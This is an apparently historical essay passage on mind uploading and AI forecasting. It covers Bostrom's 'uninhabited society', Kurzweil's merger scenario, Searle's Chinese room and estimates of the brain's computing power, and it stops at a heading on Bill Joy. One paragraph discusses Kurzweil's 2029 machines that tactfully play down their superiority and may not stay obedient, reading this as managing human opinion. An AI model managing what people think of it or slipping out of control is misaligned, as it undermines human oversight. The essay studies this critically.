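### Bostrom's uninhabited society

Nick Bostrom was much less willing to accept what competition might produce. In a letter to an editor, also posted online in November 1999, he predicted that software able to copy itself in a fraction of a second would soon run short of computing resources. Evolution would then favour beings that had discarded every human trait that did not help them reproduce. He circulated a draft of a longer argument in 2001 and published it as *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004). He cited Hanson for the economics of uploading and described two ways evolution could keep producing more complex and capable beings while removing everything people value. He claimed only that nobody had good grounds for assuming these outcomes would not happen.

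Hanson expected uploads to give up unproductive pleasures, which closely matches a scenario Bostrom called "All-Work-And-No-Fun". In it, uploads remain conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. Friendship, art, sport and jokes helped people's ancestors survive, but repetitive work might pay better in future. Some people hope play would last because it shows off a person's qualities, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubted this, partly because uploads would not need to attract mates and could pay an auditor to confirm their abilities.

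In Bostrom's other scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", researchers learn to separate the parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload can then pay a specialist company to handle its arithmetic, then its language, and eventually decisions about its own life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves slowly lose out. Eventually there might be enormously intelligent systems with nobody conscious in them, which Bostrom called "an uninhabited society". This requires a much better understanding of the brain than Hanson's uploads do, and Hanson thought that such understanding would end the upload era. Bostrom was therefore describing what might follow Hanson's scenario, and a long period of selection for efficiency would be poor preparation for it.

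The two men also disagreed about people who refuse to compete. Hanson told them to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom thought that even if such people survived and kept their property, a decline in their share of the world's wealth would be a disaster, because more efficient agents would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

Bostrom did not think markets would solve the problem. Efficient agents might steal from others or influence governments in their own favour, and people who valued leisure might gradually change their minds. Many people might want the distant future to contain joyful minds, but spend their money on something else, knowing that their own contribution would make almost no difference. A guaranteed income would not help if uploads could reproduce without limit, because the number of claimants would soon bankrupt the programme.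 Hanson's idea of compensating everyone would have the same problem if it paid each new copy.

Bostrom's solution was to tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of minds people value. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others, so he concluded that the policy would require a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, whether a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine. He admitted that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Hanson thought some people might upload and copy themselves in secret even under a world government.

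### The discussion on SL4

Bostrom announced the essay on SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list. One subscriber, Jeff Medina, doubted that competition would favour minds without conscious experience, since blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. On 1 October 2004 Michael Wilson replied that human experience depends on irrational habits of thought and poor insight into one's own mind, so a rational design would always be more efficient on the same hardware. Wilson took some comfort in the enormous room he saw for improving minds without removing experience. He did not prove that experience requires those flaws, and Medina questioned whether anyone could remove experience from a sufficiently intelligent mind that reflects on itself.

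Sebastian Hagen wrote that becoming an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he would do after uploading. Bostrom had assumed that at least some people would happily give up leisure to compete, and that their copies would then spread. Hagen's reason, however, was to get better at solving problems and finding out what was objectively right. Wilson said this was exactly what he had worried about, and that nobody should be allowed to do it unless everyone it might affect understood and approved.

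Hagen also objected that protecting happier, less efficient minds would make civilisation worse at solving problems. He thought competition from aliens was no reason to avoid this inefficiency, because two civilisations were unlikely to reach superintelligence at about the same time. Wilson agreed that the danger came from competition within a civilisation. If a singleton or something like it could control that competition, he wrote, less efficient minds would just take longer to get things done, and he questioned the need to hurry.

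## What part did uploading play in Kurzweil's forecast?

Ray Kurzweil expected AI to arrive before uploads. Hanson expected the opposite because he thought nobody would know how to program a mind, but Kurzweil thought scans of the human brain would teach engineers how to build intelligent machines. He expected those machines to pass for human before anyone could copy a whole person, so uploading would come too late to protect people from the first of them. His optimism rested on a wider merger of people and machines, and uploading was only one way to take part in it.

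### Machines first, copies later

Kurzweil based his dates on what he called the law of accelerating returns. By this law, each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress keeps speeding up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the pace was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

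He applied this to brain scanners as well as computers. When the human genome project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of existing machines, yet it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. But genome researchers knew they needed to find a sequence made up of four chemical letters, while nobody could be sure which details of a brain a scanner would have to record.

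Scientists could already make destructive scans of frozen brains, though slowly. A condemned killer had agreed to have his whole body scanned in this way, but the resulting ten-billion-byte scan was too coarse to show the connections between his neurons. For living brains, Kurzweil relied on *nanobots*, robots the size of blood cells, which he expected by about 2030. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, record every neuron they passed and transmit the data wirelessly. In *Intelligent Machines*, a January 2000 interview with MIT Technology Review, he said that every aspect of this was feasible except the size and the cost, but the method depended on robots small enough to fit inside a capillary.

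Kurzweil thought engineers would mostly use brain scans to learn the brain's methods and build them into machines, which would not require copying every connection. A full record of one brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but he estimated that the genetic instructions for its initial design took up only about a hundred million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had already turned research on the human auditory system into software that could locate and identify sounds.

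The more controversial use was to copy a particular person, including their memories. In *Partisan Review*, Kurzweil (2000) imagined somebody scanning his brain and recreating it in a computer in 2035. As Hanson had said, this would require understanding the brain's small parts but not how the whole produces thought. Kurzweil still expected AI first. One reason is that a half-finished map of the brain is useful to an AI designer but not to someone who wants to be uploaded.

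Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, set out the stages in chapters that each describe a single year.

| Year | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A $1,000 computer roughly matches the computing power of a brain | Some people have relationships with automated personalities |
| 2029 | Computers appear to pass forms of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person | Implants for memory and reasoning are coming into use; researchers have decoded fewer than half of the brain's regions |
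| 2099 | Machines based on extended models of the human brain claim to be human | Software-based people far outnumber those who still think with neurons |

These chapters end with conversations between Kurzweil and Molly, an invented woman who lives through the century. In 2029 she works with a census commission that cannot decide who counts as a person. Some programs claim to have once been particular people, but they only imitate those people's personalities, and the commission refuses to count them. It will reconsider when scans cover most of the brain. So Kurzweil's 2029 has machines that can pass for human, but no complete uploads. Molly's own transfer happens later, in stages over ten years. In a later talk, Kurzweil put human-level AI in 2029 and uploading in the 2040s.

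### Why there would be no rival

Kurzweil expected most people to begin merging with machines long before they uploaded. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute had built transistors that could detect when a nearby neuron fired, or make it fire, and had used them to steer a living leech from a computer. Nanobots with the same ability could sit beside the nerve fibres that carry sensory signals and replace those signals with virtual ones. Kurzweil thought the nanobots would later add new connections and expand human memory a trillionfold. The biological part of such a mind would stay the same size while the rest kept growing. It would soon do a negligible share of the thinking, and a full upload would then be a small step.

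Kurzweil could predict machines far more intelligent than people without sounding alarmed because he expected people and machines to become one civilisation, leaving no separate rival to fear. The New Republic's *The Prophet* contrasts his idea with the popular image of AI as HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001* that turns on its creators. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, an article for *Psychology Today*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that "this is not an alien invasion", because the new intelligence would emerge from within a civilisation that already combined humans and machines.

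Kurzweil's argument conflates two kinds of merger. In one, living people add machinery to their own minds, so the successors begin as existing people. In the other, engineers build separate machines using methods learned from brains, and Kurzweil calls the machines human because their design came from human brains. He asked rhetorically what difference there could be between a brain enhanced a trillionfold by implants and a computer based on brain scans and then extended a trillionfold. One difference is that the enhanced brain started with a person's attachments and loyalties, though Moravec and Vinge doubted these would last. The computer may have inherited only a good way of recognising faces or sounds.

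Kurzweil had noticed the problem himself. In the prologue to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he wrote that machines modelled on human intelligence would have goals with implicit values, "although not necessarily the same values and emotions that humans exhibit". He also described "true competition to the full range of human thought". A machine can be a product of human civilisation and still compete with humans.

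### Before the merger is complete

People would need some other protection between the arrival of machines that can pass for human and the time when most people have merged with them. The likeliest place to find it is Kurzweil's chapter on 2029. By then more than 99 per cent of all computing capacity, human brains included, is nonhuman. Virtual magistrates make most court decisions, officially as agents of a human judge. People realise that they can no longer disengage from machine intelligence, and nobody resists it effectively. Kurzweil explains the calm by saying that engineers "initially" designed the machines to be subservient, so they have never seemed threatening. He adds that the machines seldom insist on their own superiority, because the subject is politically sensitive.

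This offers little protection, because Kurzweil does not explain how the engineers made the machines obedient or why they would stay obedient once they were learning without human help. Their tact is hardly reassuring either, since a machine that plays down its superiority for political reasons is already managing what people think of it. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and dispel the illusion that people have a hand on the plug.

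The merger would also bring dangers. In *Psychology Today* Kurzweil asked who would control the nanobots in people's heads, and who else the nanobots might be communicating with. A government, an extremist group or one clever person could put trillions of them in the water supply and use them to watch or even control people's thoughts. Full uploads have a similar weakness. In Kurzweil's 2099, security agencies worry most about software viruses, and scanning for them reportedly takes up more than half of the computation on the network where people live. Molly mentions in passing that 90 per cent of the network's capacity once disappeared, and that nobody ever properly explained why. Kurzweil expected defences to keep pace with such threats, as they had with computer viruses, and made this part of his answer to Bill Joy.

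In Kurzweil's 2099, people who decline to merge are called MOSHs, for "mostly original substrate humans", and "grandfather legislation" protects them. Molly says her kind respect MOSHs as part of their own heritage. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that superhuman minds would seem to biological humans like "transcendent servants", and that looking after the humans would take only a trivial part of those minds' power. Vinge had described almost the same arrangement in 1993, but as something people might wish for.

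Kurzweil is probably right that kindness to the MOSHs would require very little, but it may be just as easy to withdraw. He says that MOSHs in 2099 cannot take a meaningful part in conversations with enhanced people, so they could hardly defend the law if somebody proposed to repeal it. Molly also says that anyone who does serious work has to be "on the other side", so refusing enhancement means giving up such work. She suspects that even a leader of the movement to remain a MOSH has a secret implant.

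He did not think anyone could stop the process, because it would consist of millions of small, profitable advances. At his own speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last, and a competitor that fell behind went out of business. He wrote that stopping the process would mean repealing capitalism. He also wanted it to happen. He called the Singularity the goal of our civilisation and described freeing the mind from its biological limits as a spiritual quest. He therefore thought uploading was desirable and, as part of the merger, inevitable. In these works he never argues that an upload would be less dangerous than an engineered AI. He regarded both as human, so he had little reason to compare them.

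### Old Ray and New Ray

The merger keeps a civilisation going, but anyone considering uploading will want to know whether they would survive it. Kurzweil examined that question using himself as the example.

Kurzweil started from a view close to Moravec's pattern identity. Because the particles in his body are always changing, he compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes around rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water passes through in milliseconds. If he is the pattern, then a scanned copy, New Ray, should be him. New Ray would certainly say so. He would remember growing up in Queens and walking into the scanner, and he would be delighted that the technology worked.

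Suppose that nanobots scan Old Ray's brain while he sleeps, without his knowledge. In the morning, someone tells him that his copy, New Ray, is running and that his old brain is no longer needed. Old Ray might wish New Ray well, but he would conclude that New Ray is somebody else, because he himself is still here.

Kurzweil then imagined having his brain replaced gradually. After each step he feels like the same man, and his friends agree. Yet the result is the same machine that the scanner would have produced, and the old brain no longer exists. He concluded that gradual replacement amounts to scanning Ray and then terminating him, "even if we never saw him missing". But ordinary life also replaces the body's material bit by bit, so he wondered whether, by the same reasoning, he was constantly being replaced by someone very similar.

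Kurzweil left the puzzle unresolved, joking that he was running out of philosophical hands. The trouble comes from his claim that the two procedures are essentially identical because they produce the same result. He does not explain why the difference in process should not matter. Someone who thinks survival depends on an unbroken process would reject his claim, just as they could accept Moravec's slow operation and refuse his scan.

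Kurzweil was more definite about what people would come to believe. Uploads would be so intelligent and convincing that others would accept their claims, which he called a political prediction rather than a philosophical argument. When he asks Molly in 2099 whether she is the same person who went into the scanner, she replies impatiently that people settled that question at least twenty years ago. He points out that she would think so, since she is the upload. Later they discuss uploads who are campaigning for the right to die by having every copy of themselves destroyed, and Molly can see both sides. He asks what would happen if the authorities secretly kept one copy and started it up later. The person who had asked to die would never know, which is odd if the copy and the original are the same person, and Molly admits that she is confused.

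Kurzweil also qualified the idea that an upload could last "forever". He argued that its "mind file" would outlast any one computer only if somebody kept backing it up and moving it to new formats. As an example of the problem, he pointed to the difficulty of reading a magnetic tape from a 1970s minicomputer.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and rejected its account of the mind. His criticism and Kurzweil's reply appeared together in the 2002 collection *Are We Spiritual Machines?*

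Searle relied on a thought experiment he had used for years, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together answers that convince them he speaks the language. Searle argued that a computer likewise handles symbols according to rules without understanding them. He thought that brains cause consciousness through particular biological processes, and that a computer model of those processes would no more be conscious than a model of the stomach could digest a pizza.

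Kurzweil replied that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that any understanding would belong to the whole system. In the same way, a brain understands English even though none of its individual neurons does. He also objected that a man with a rule book misrepresents the machines he had in mind, which would reproduce the brain's vast networks of simultaneous activity.

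The reply shows that Searle has not ruled out conscious machines, but it gives no reason to think that an upload would be one. Kurzweil had conceded in 2001 that no objective test could settle whether anything is conscious. The pizza comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because a model of a calculation does calculate, and the two men disagreed about whether consciousness is more like calculation or digestion.

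If Searle was right, the merger would be a catastrophe that nobody noticed, because people would keep reporting that all was well as they replaced more and more of their brains. The result would resemble Bostrom's uninhabited society. If everyone came to believe the uploads, as Kurzweil predicted, the mistake would be harder to correct. Searle's objection is also no reason to worry less about engineered AI, since a machine could outcompete people without being conscious.

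### What he has kept and changed

Kurzweil's dates have moved very little. The publisher of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) traces his prediction of human-level AI by 2029 to the 1999 book. He dated the Singularity to 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but in the new book he says only that it will come some time in the 2040s, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*. He still gives the 2045 date in public statements. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his repeated claims that AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. This is a firmer date for the merger than he gave in 1999, when he described it as a strong trend in 2099.

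The order has stayed the same too, with capable machines first and the merger afterwards. But the language models of the 2020s learned mainly from enormous quantities of human writing, and building them did not require scanning a human brain in detail, the route Kurzweil thought most compelling. He anticipated part of this in 1999, when he predicted that computers would read all the world's literature. Training on text still weakens the claim that AI would be human because its design came from the brain. His defenders can say that a machine trained on human writing is human in another way, though it has learned from descriptions of cruelty as well as kindness.

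Kurzweil has also become more interested in imitations of people. In 1999 he agreed with Molly's commission that a program imitating someone's personality should not count as that person, and said that only a full neural scan would do. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he describes talking to a chatbot built from his late father's writings. The chatbot resembles the portable mimic that Moravec had proposed, and it needs no brain scan.

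Kurzweil was still interested in the identity puzzle in 2020. When he chose three essays in *celebrating* to mark fifteen years since *The Singularity Is Near*, he put "Who am I — What am I" first.

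## How did estimates of the brain's computing power set the date?

Kurzweil dated his forecast using an estimate of the brain's computing power and a trend in the price of computers. Most of the other writers worked the same way. They estimated how many operations per second would match a brain, decided what a buyer would pay for a machine that fast, and used the trend to find the year when it would fall to that price. The method gives the same year for an upload and an engineered AI, though the two may need very different amounts of computing.

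### Scaling up from the eye

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled how his estimate of the brain's computing power had changed. In the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and arrived at about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. AI researchers' computers could do a million. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing machines were fast enough and that the field only lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought a project on the scale of Apollo could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers and match his estimate for the brain in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

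Nobody started such a project, and for *Mind Children* (1988) Moravec looked for a firmer basis. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that matching a retina would take 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10<sup>13</sup> for the whole brain, which he equated in 1991 with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030.

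Ten years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out a revised version step by step. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina is worth

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second,

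or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. He now scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much bigger than those in the retina.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for the estimate. The support is very weak, because he had no independent way to measure that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would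 have sounded just as plausible.

Moravec did not expect anyone to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and predicted that home computers would be powerful enough before 2030. Since 1988, he had raised the required computing speed tenfold and lowered the target price tenfold, but the date hardly changed because computing had been getting cheaper more quickly in the 1990s.

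### Counting the connections

Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) compared three methods. His own version of the retina calculation gave between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Counting synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, gave a higher figure of 10<sup>16</sup>, based on about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses each working ten times a second.

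Merkle's third method set a limit based on energy. A nerve impulse discharges the voltage across the cell's membrane, and he calculated that restoring it takes 5 × 10<sup>-15</sup> joules for every millimetre the impulse travels. The brain uses about 25 watts. If 10 of those watts go to signalling, all its impulses together can travel at most 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> millimetres a second. To convert distance into operations, he noted that a person can recognise a picture in a tenth of a second. In that time a signal travels about 100 millimetres and can pass at most 100 synapses, so he allowed one synapse per millimetre. He concluded that the brain does between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. He expected hardware to pass that soon but gave no year.

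Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the result, 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, down to 10<sup>17</sup> and treated it as an upper bound, with Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> as the lower bound. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to such machines.

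In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He called this figure conservatively high and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010. He gave two slightly different dates for a $1,000 machine that could match it.

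| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> | $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Synapse count, retina and energy use | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> | No year |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10<sup>14</sup> | Home computers before 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Moravec's figure as lower bound, signals between neurons as upper | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | Best supercomputers between 2004 and 2024 |
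| Kurzweil, 2001 | Neurons × connections × calculations per second | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 computer around 2020 or 2023 (2019 in his 1999 book) |

Merkle's energy limit suggests that the larger figures are too high. Kurzweil's total is ten times what Merkle's 10 watts could power, and Bostrom's is 25 times, even before he multiplies by the number of bits in each signal. Merkle thought his limit was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The estimates probably differ mainly because Merkle assumed ten signals a second at each synapse, while the others assumed 100 or 200.

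### Efficient code or a faithful copy

Moravec estimated how much computing the best available program would need to do the same job as a piece of brain tissue, while Kurzweil, like Bostrom in his upper bound, estimated how many signals pass between neurons. Moravec thought that counting signals was a poor way to measure computation, because the final result matters, "not the fuss in doing it".

His total of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second works out to 1,000 for each neuron. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed very efficient programs that would each imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons.

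That assumption is reasonable for engineered AI, because its designers can use any code that works, and the vision programs in Moravec's comparison did not copy the retina's cells. It is much harder to defend for uploading. A programmer has to know what a thousand neurons do to replace them with a short program, and one of the main attractions of uploading was that nobody would need to know this. The retina is also a misleading example, because one person's retina detects edges in much the same way as another's. A person's memories and character depend on how their brain differs from other people's, and a program that did only the tissue's general job would lose those differences.

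Bostrom noticed part of this problem. He wrote that engineers could use the efficient modules to save computing power only after human-level AI existed, unless they could develop those modules without first building a whole brain. The first upload would therefore probably have to run the slow, detailed way.

Even Kurzweil's figure may be too low for that, since he counted only one calculation each time a connection was active. Grace (2015) cites a later estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom of 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for simulating a brain as a network of neurons that fire in pulses. In 2005 a Swiss institute and IBM launched Blue Brain, a project to model a column of 10,000 neurons, including the channels in their membranes. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in that much detail would take more computing power, about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. Hanson's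 working assumption for uploads, 10<sup>15</sup>, was much closer to Moravec's figure for efficient code.

Going from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> takes about 13 doublings, or 20 years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. Moravec had offered uploading as a way for people to keep up with the machines, but by these writers' own method, affordable hardware for engineered AI would arrive about 20 years before affordable hardware for uploads.

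An upload could run on weaker hardware if it ran slowly. Vinge mentioned that an artificial mind might be "literally slow", though he considered this far-fetched. At a thousandth of normal speed, an upload would take almost three years to live through one day. That might satisfy someone who only wanted to survive, but the upload couldn't keep up with the outside world.

### How much an error moves the date

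Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> gives a date of 2028. If the brain needs a thousand times as much computing power, that takes about ten more doublings, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Ten doublings take 15 years, so the date becomes 2043. If the brain needs a thousand times less, the date becomes 2013. In general, an error by a factor of *E* moves the date by 1.5 × log<sub>2</sub>*E* years.

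Kurzweil was relaxed about errors in his figures because he expected computing power to keep doubling. He told an audience in 2000 that even a billionfold error would change the date by only a quarter of a century. A billion is about 30 doublings, which would take 45 years at 18 months each, but he expected the doublings to speed up. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he halved his figure for the brain to 10<sup>16</sup> but still expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain around 2023.

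Experts' estimates of the brain's computing power differed by far more than a factor of a thousand. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, which made parallel supercomputers, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a thousandfold gap would close in about 2007 and a ten-billionfold gap in about 2042. Vinge's range for the Singularity, 2005 to 2030, falls within the majority's range for hardware alone.

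Vinge expected hardware progress to level off before matching the brain if the pessimists were right, so he did not simply add 35 years to the date. Adding years to correct for an error in the estimate works only while the hardware trend continues.

The predicted date depended as much on how fast computers improved as on how much computing power the brain was thought to have. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec wrote that personal computers in 1999 were a million times too weak, a gap of 20 doublings. Closing that gap would take 20 years at the pace of the 1990s, when power for a given price doubled roughly every year, 30 years at the pace of the 1980s, and 40 years at the earlier pace of one doubling every two years. A return to the slowest pace would therefore delay the date by 20 years. At the fastest pace, underestimating the brain's power a millionfold would cause the same delay.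 Bostrom was more careful than most and trusted the trend for only about fifteen years ahead.

### What the hardware date leaves out

A computer as fast as a brain would still need software. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published Moravec's 1998 paper, comments from readers, and his replies. Hanson (1998) was the most persistent critic in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*.

Moravec had blamed AI's slow progress on a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers had bought cheaper computers as their budgets shrank. Hanson replied that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

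Moravec took this seriously enough to build a small model. It starts with 1,000 researchers, who each cost $100,000 a year and have computers that cost the same, and assumes that computing power for a given price doubles every year. Their machines become powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. If the funder fires seven eighths of the researchers and spends the savings on hardware, this happens in year 17, or in year 14 if only ten researchers are kept. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since discoveries depend partly on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop now and hire millions on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

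The model supported Hanson's case more than Moravec's. If AI needs a lot of human trial and error, the hardware date is only the earliest that AI could arrive, and no one can estimate from computer prices how long the remaining work will take.

Hanson also questioned Moravec's examples. Chess, vision and speech recognition had improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on speed. They worked instead on problems where the obstacle seemed to be a lack of knowledge, which faster computers would not supply. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would provide the knowledge, and conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got far more computing power.

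Anders Sandberg preferred to compare numbers of neurons, because the retina is unusually regular and flat. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But Moravec had multiplied his figure for the retina by 100,000, so Sandberg's ratio implies a lower estimate. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on signals between columns of cells in the cortex, was higher than Moravec's, at 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Paul Hughes suggested that microtubules, tiny structures inside each neuron, also compute, which would raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had measured what the retina does as a whole, so his figure already included whatever its microtubules contribute.

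This is a good reply if the goal is engineered AI. An uploader would still need to know whether microtubules store anything that makes one person different from another, which measuring a retina's output cannot show. The physicist Włodzisław Duch saw no evidence that microtubules compute at all. His more practical concern was that researchers could simulate a few neurons well or many crudely, and he thought the crude ones could not do the same job. Many of the brain's connections were also still unknown.

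The price of computing also can't tell us when anyone will be able to record the brain's connections. Kurzweil expected scanners to improve exponentially too, and mentioned a plan by Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon University to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years for the easier task of learning enough of the brain's basic principles to build an AI on them, without copying anyone's brain.

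Uploading hardly came up in the commentary. Moravec had compared the progress of AI to a flood that slowly covers the landscape of human skills, and proposed building "Arks". In March 1999 a reader, D. Lloyd Jarmusch, asked how to build or board one and how best to achieve "virtual immortality", but the journal printed no reply.

The writers disagreed about how long the software would take to develop. Dan Clemmensen argued that reprogrammable chips could generalise Deep Blue's approach, in which case adequate hardware already existed in 1998 and human-level AI was "merely" a small matter of programming. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines with 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after the date he gave for the hardware.

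### How the forecasts fared

The forecasts for supercomputers were fairly accurate. Bostrom noted in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second by October 2005, so it passed Moravec's figure within the period Bostrom had given. China's Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> in 2013, three years later than he had forecast. Summit, an American supercomputer, passed Bostrom's upper bound of 10<sup>17</sup> in 2018, also within the period he had given.

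Forecasts for cheap computers are harder to judge. Grace reports that in 2009 Moravec thought price reductions had slowed and allowed another 20 or 30 years, though she knew of no evidence for the slowdown. In 2015 the research group AI Impacts estimated that hardware equal to a brain cost between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour, depending on whose estimate of the brain was right. Its *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* described the date as lost in a "half-century long haze". Decades of work had not narrowed the range of dates much by May 2020, when AI Impacts' updated *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gave a 30 per cent chance that such hardware already existed at the cost of running a human brain, and a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive after 2040.

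In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. Its peak speed is roughly 10<sup>14</sup> arithmetic operations per second. On the card's peak speed alone, leaving out the rest of the computer, the hardware Moravec predicted arrived about five years early. The same card is almost 200 times too slow for Kurzweil's 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, which he had expected for $1,000 by 2023. It is much faster at the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use, which closes some but not all of that gap. Kurzweil later said that he had derived a figure of about 10<sup>14</sup> and used a range up to 10<sup>16</sup> to be conservative. By the lower figure, he was roughly on time. Clemmensen was partly right too, because this cheap computing power came from specialised chips, whose advantage Moravec had thought might be fleeting.

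Scanning moved much more slowly. In 2024 an international team published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another team mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, a volume equal to about one part in 1.5 million of a human brain. Researchers used the fly map to build a working model of the fly's brain with highly simplified neurons, and it correctly predicted which cells respond to tastes and help to start feeding. This is a success for modelling a brain from its wiring, but nobody has shown that such a model keeps what an individual fly had learned.

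By 2026, engineered AI could do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, but no one had scanned a human brain in enough detail to attempt an upload. Moravec had foreseen part of how this AI would develop. In the 1998 paper, he predicted that large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones in robots, would learn from huge sets of examples and that manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller machines.

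Hanson's scenario required a period when computers were as powerful as brains but nobody knew how to make them think. By Moravec's estimate, that period began with the supercomputers of 2005 and lasted well over a decade. A detailed simulation might need 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and by that figure the period hardly occurred, because no supercomputer reached that speed on the standard test until 2022. In either case, nobody had a scanned human brain to run.

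## Why did Bill Joy reject this future, and how was he answered?

Bill Joy believed the hardware forecasts, and they frightened him. He had helped design three microprocessor families at Sun Microsystems, and until 1999 he expected chips to reach physical limits around 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, had become practical. Joy concluded that computers might keep improving for another 30 years. By 2030, he thought, mass-produced machines could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for everything Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that he might be making the tools for a technology that would replace humanity.

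### How Joy arrived at relinquishment

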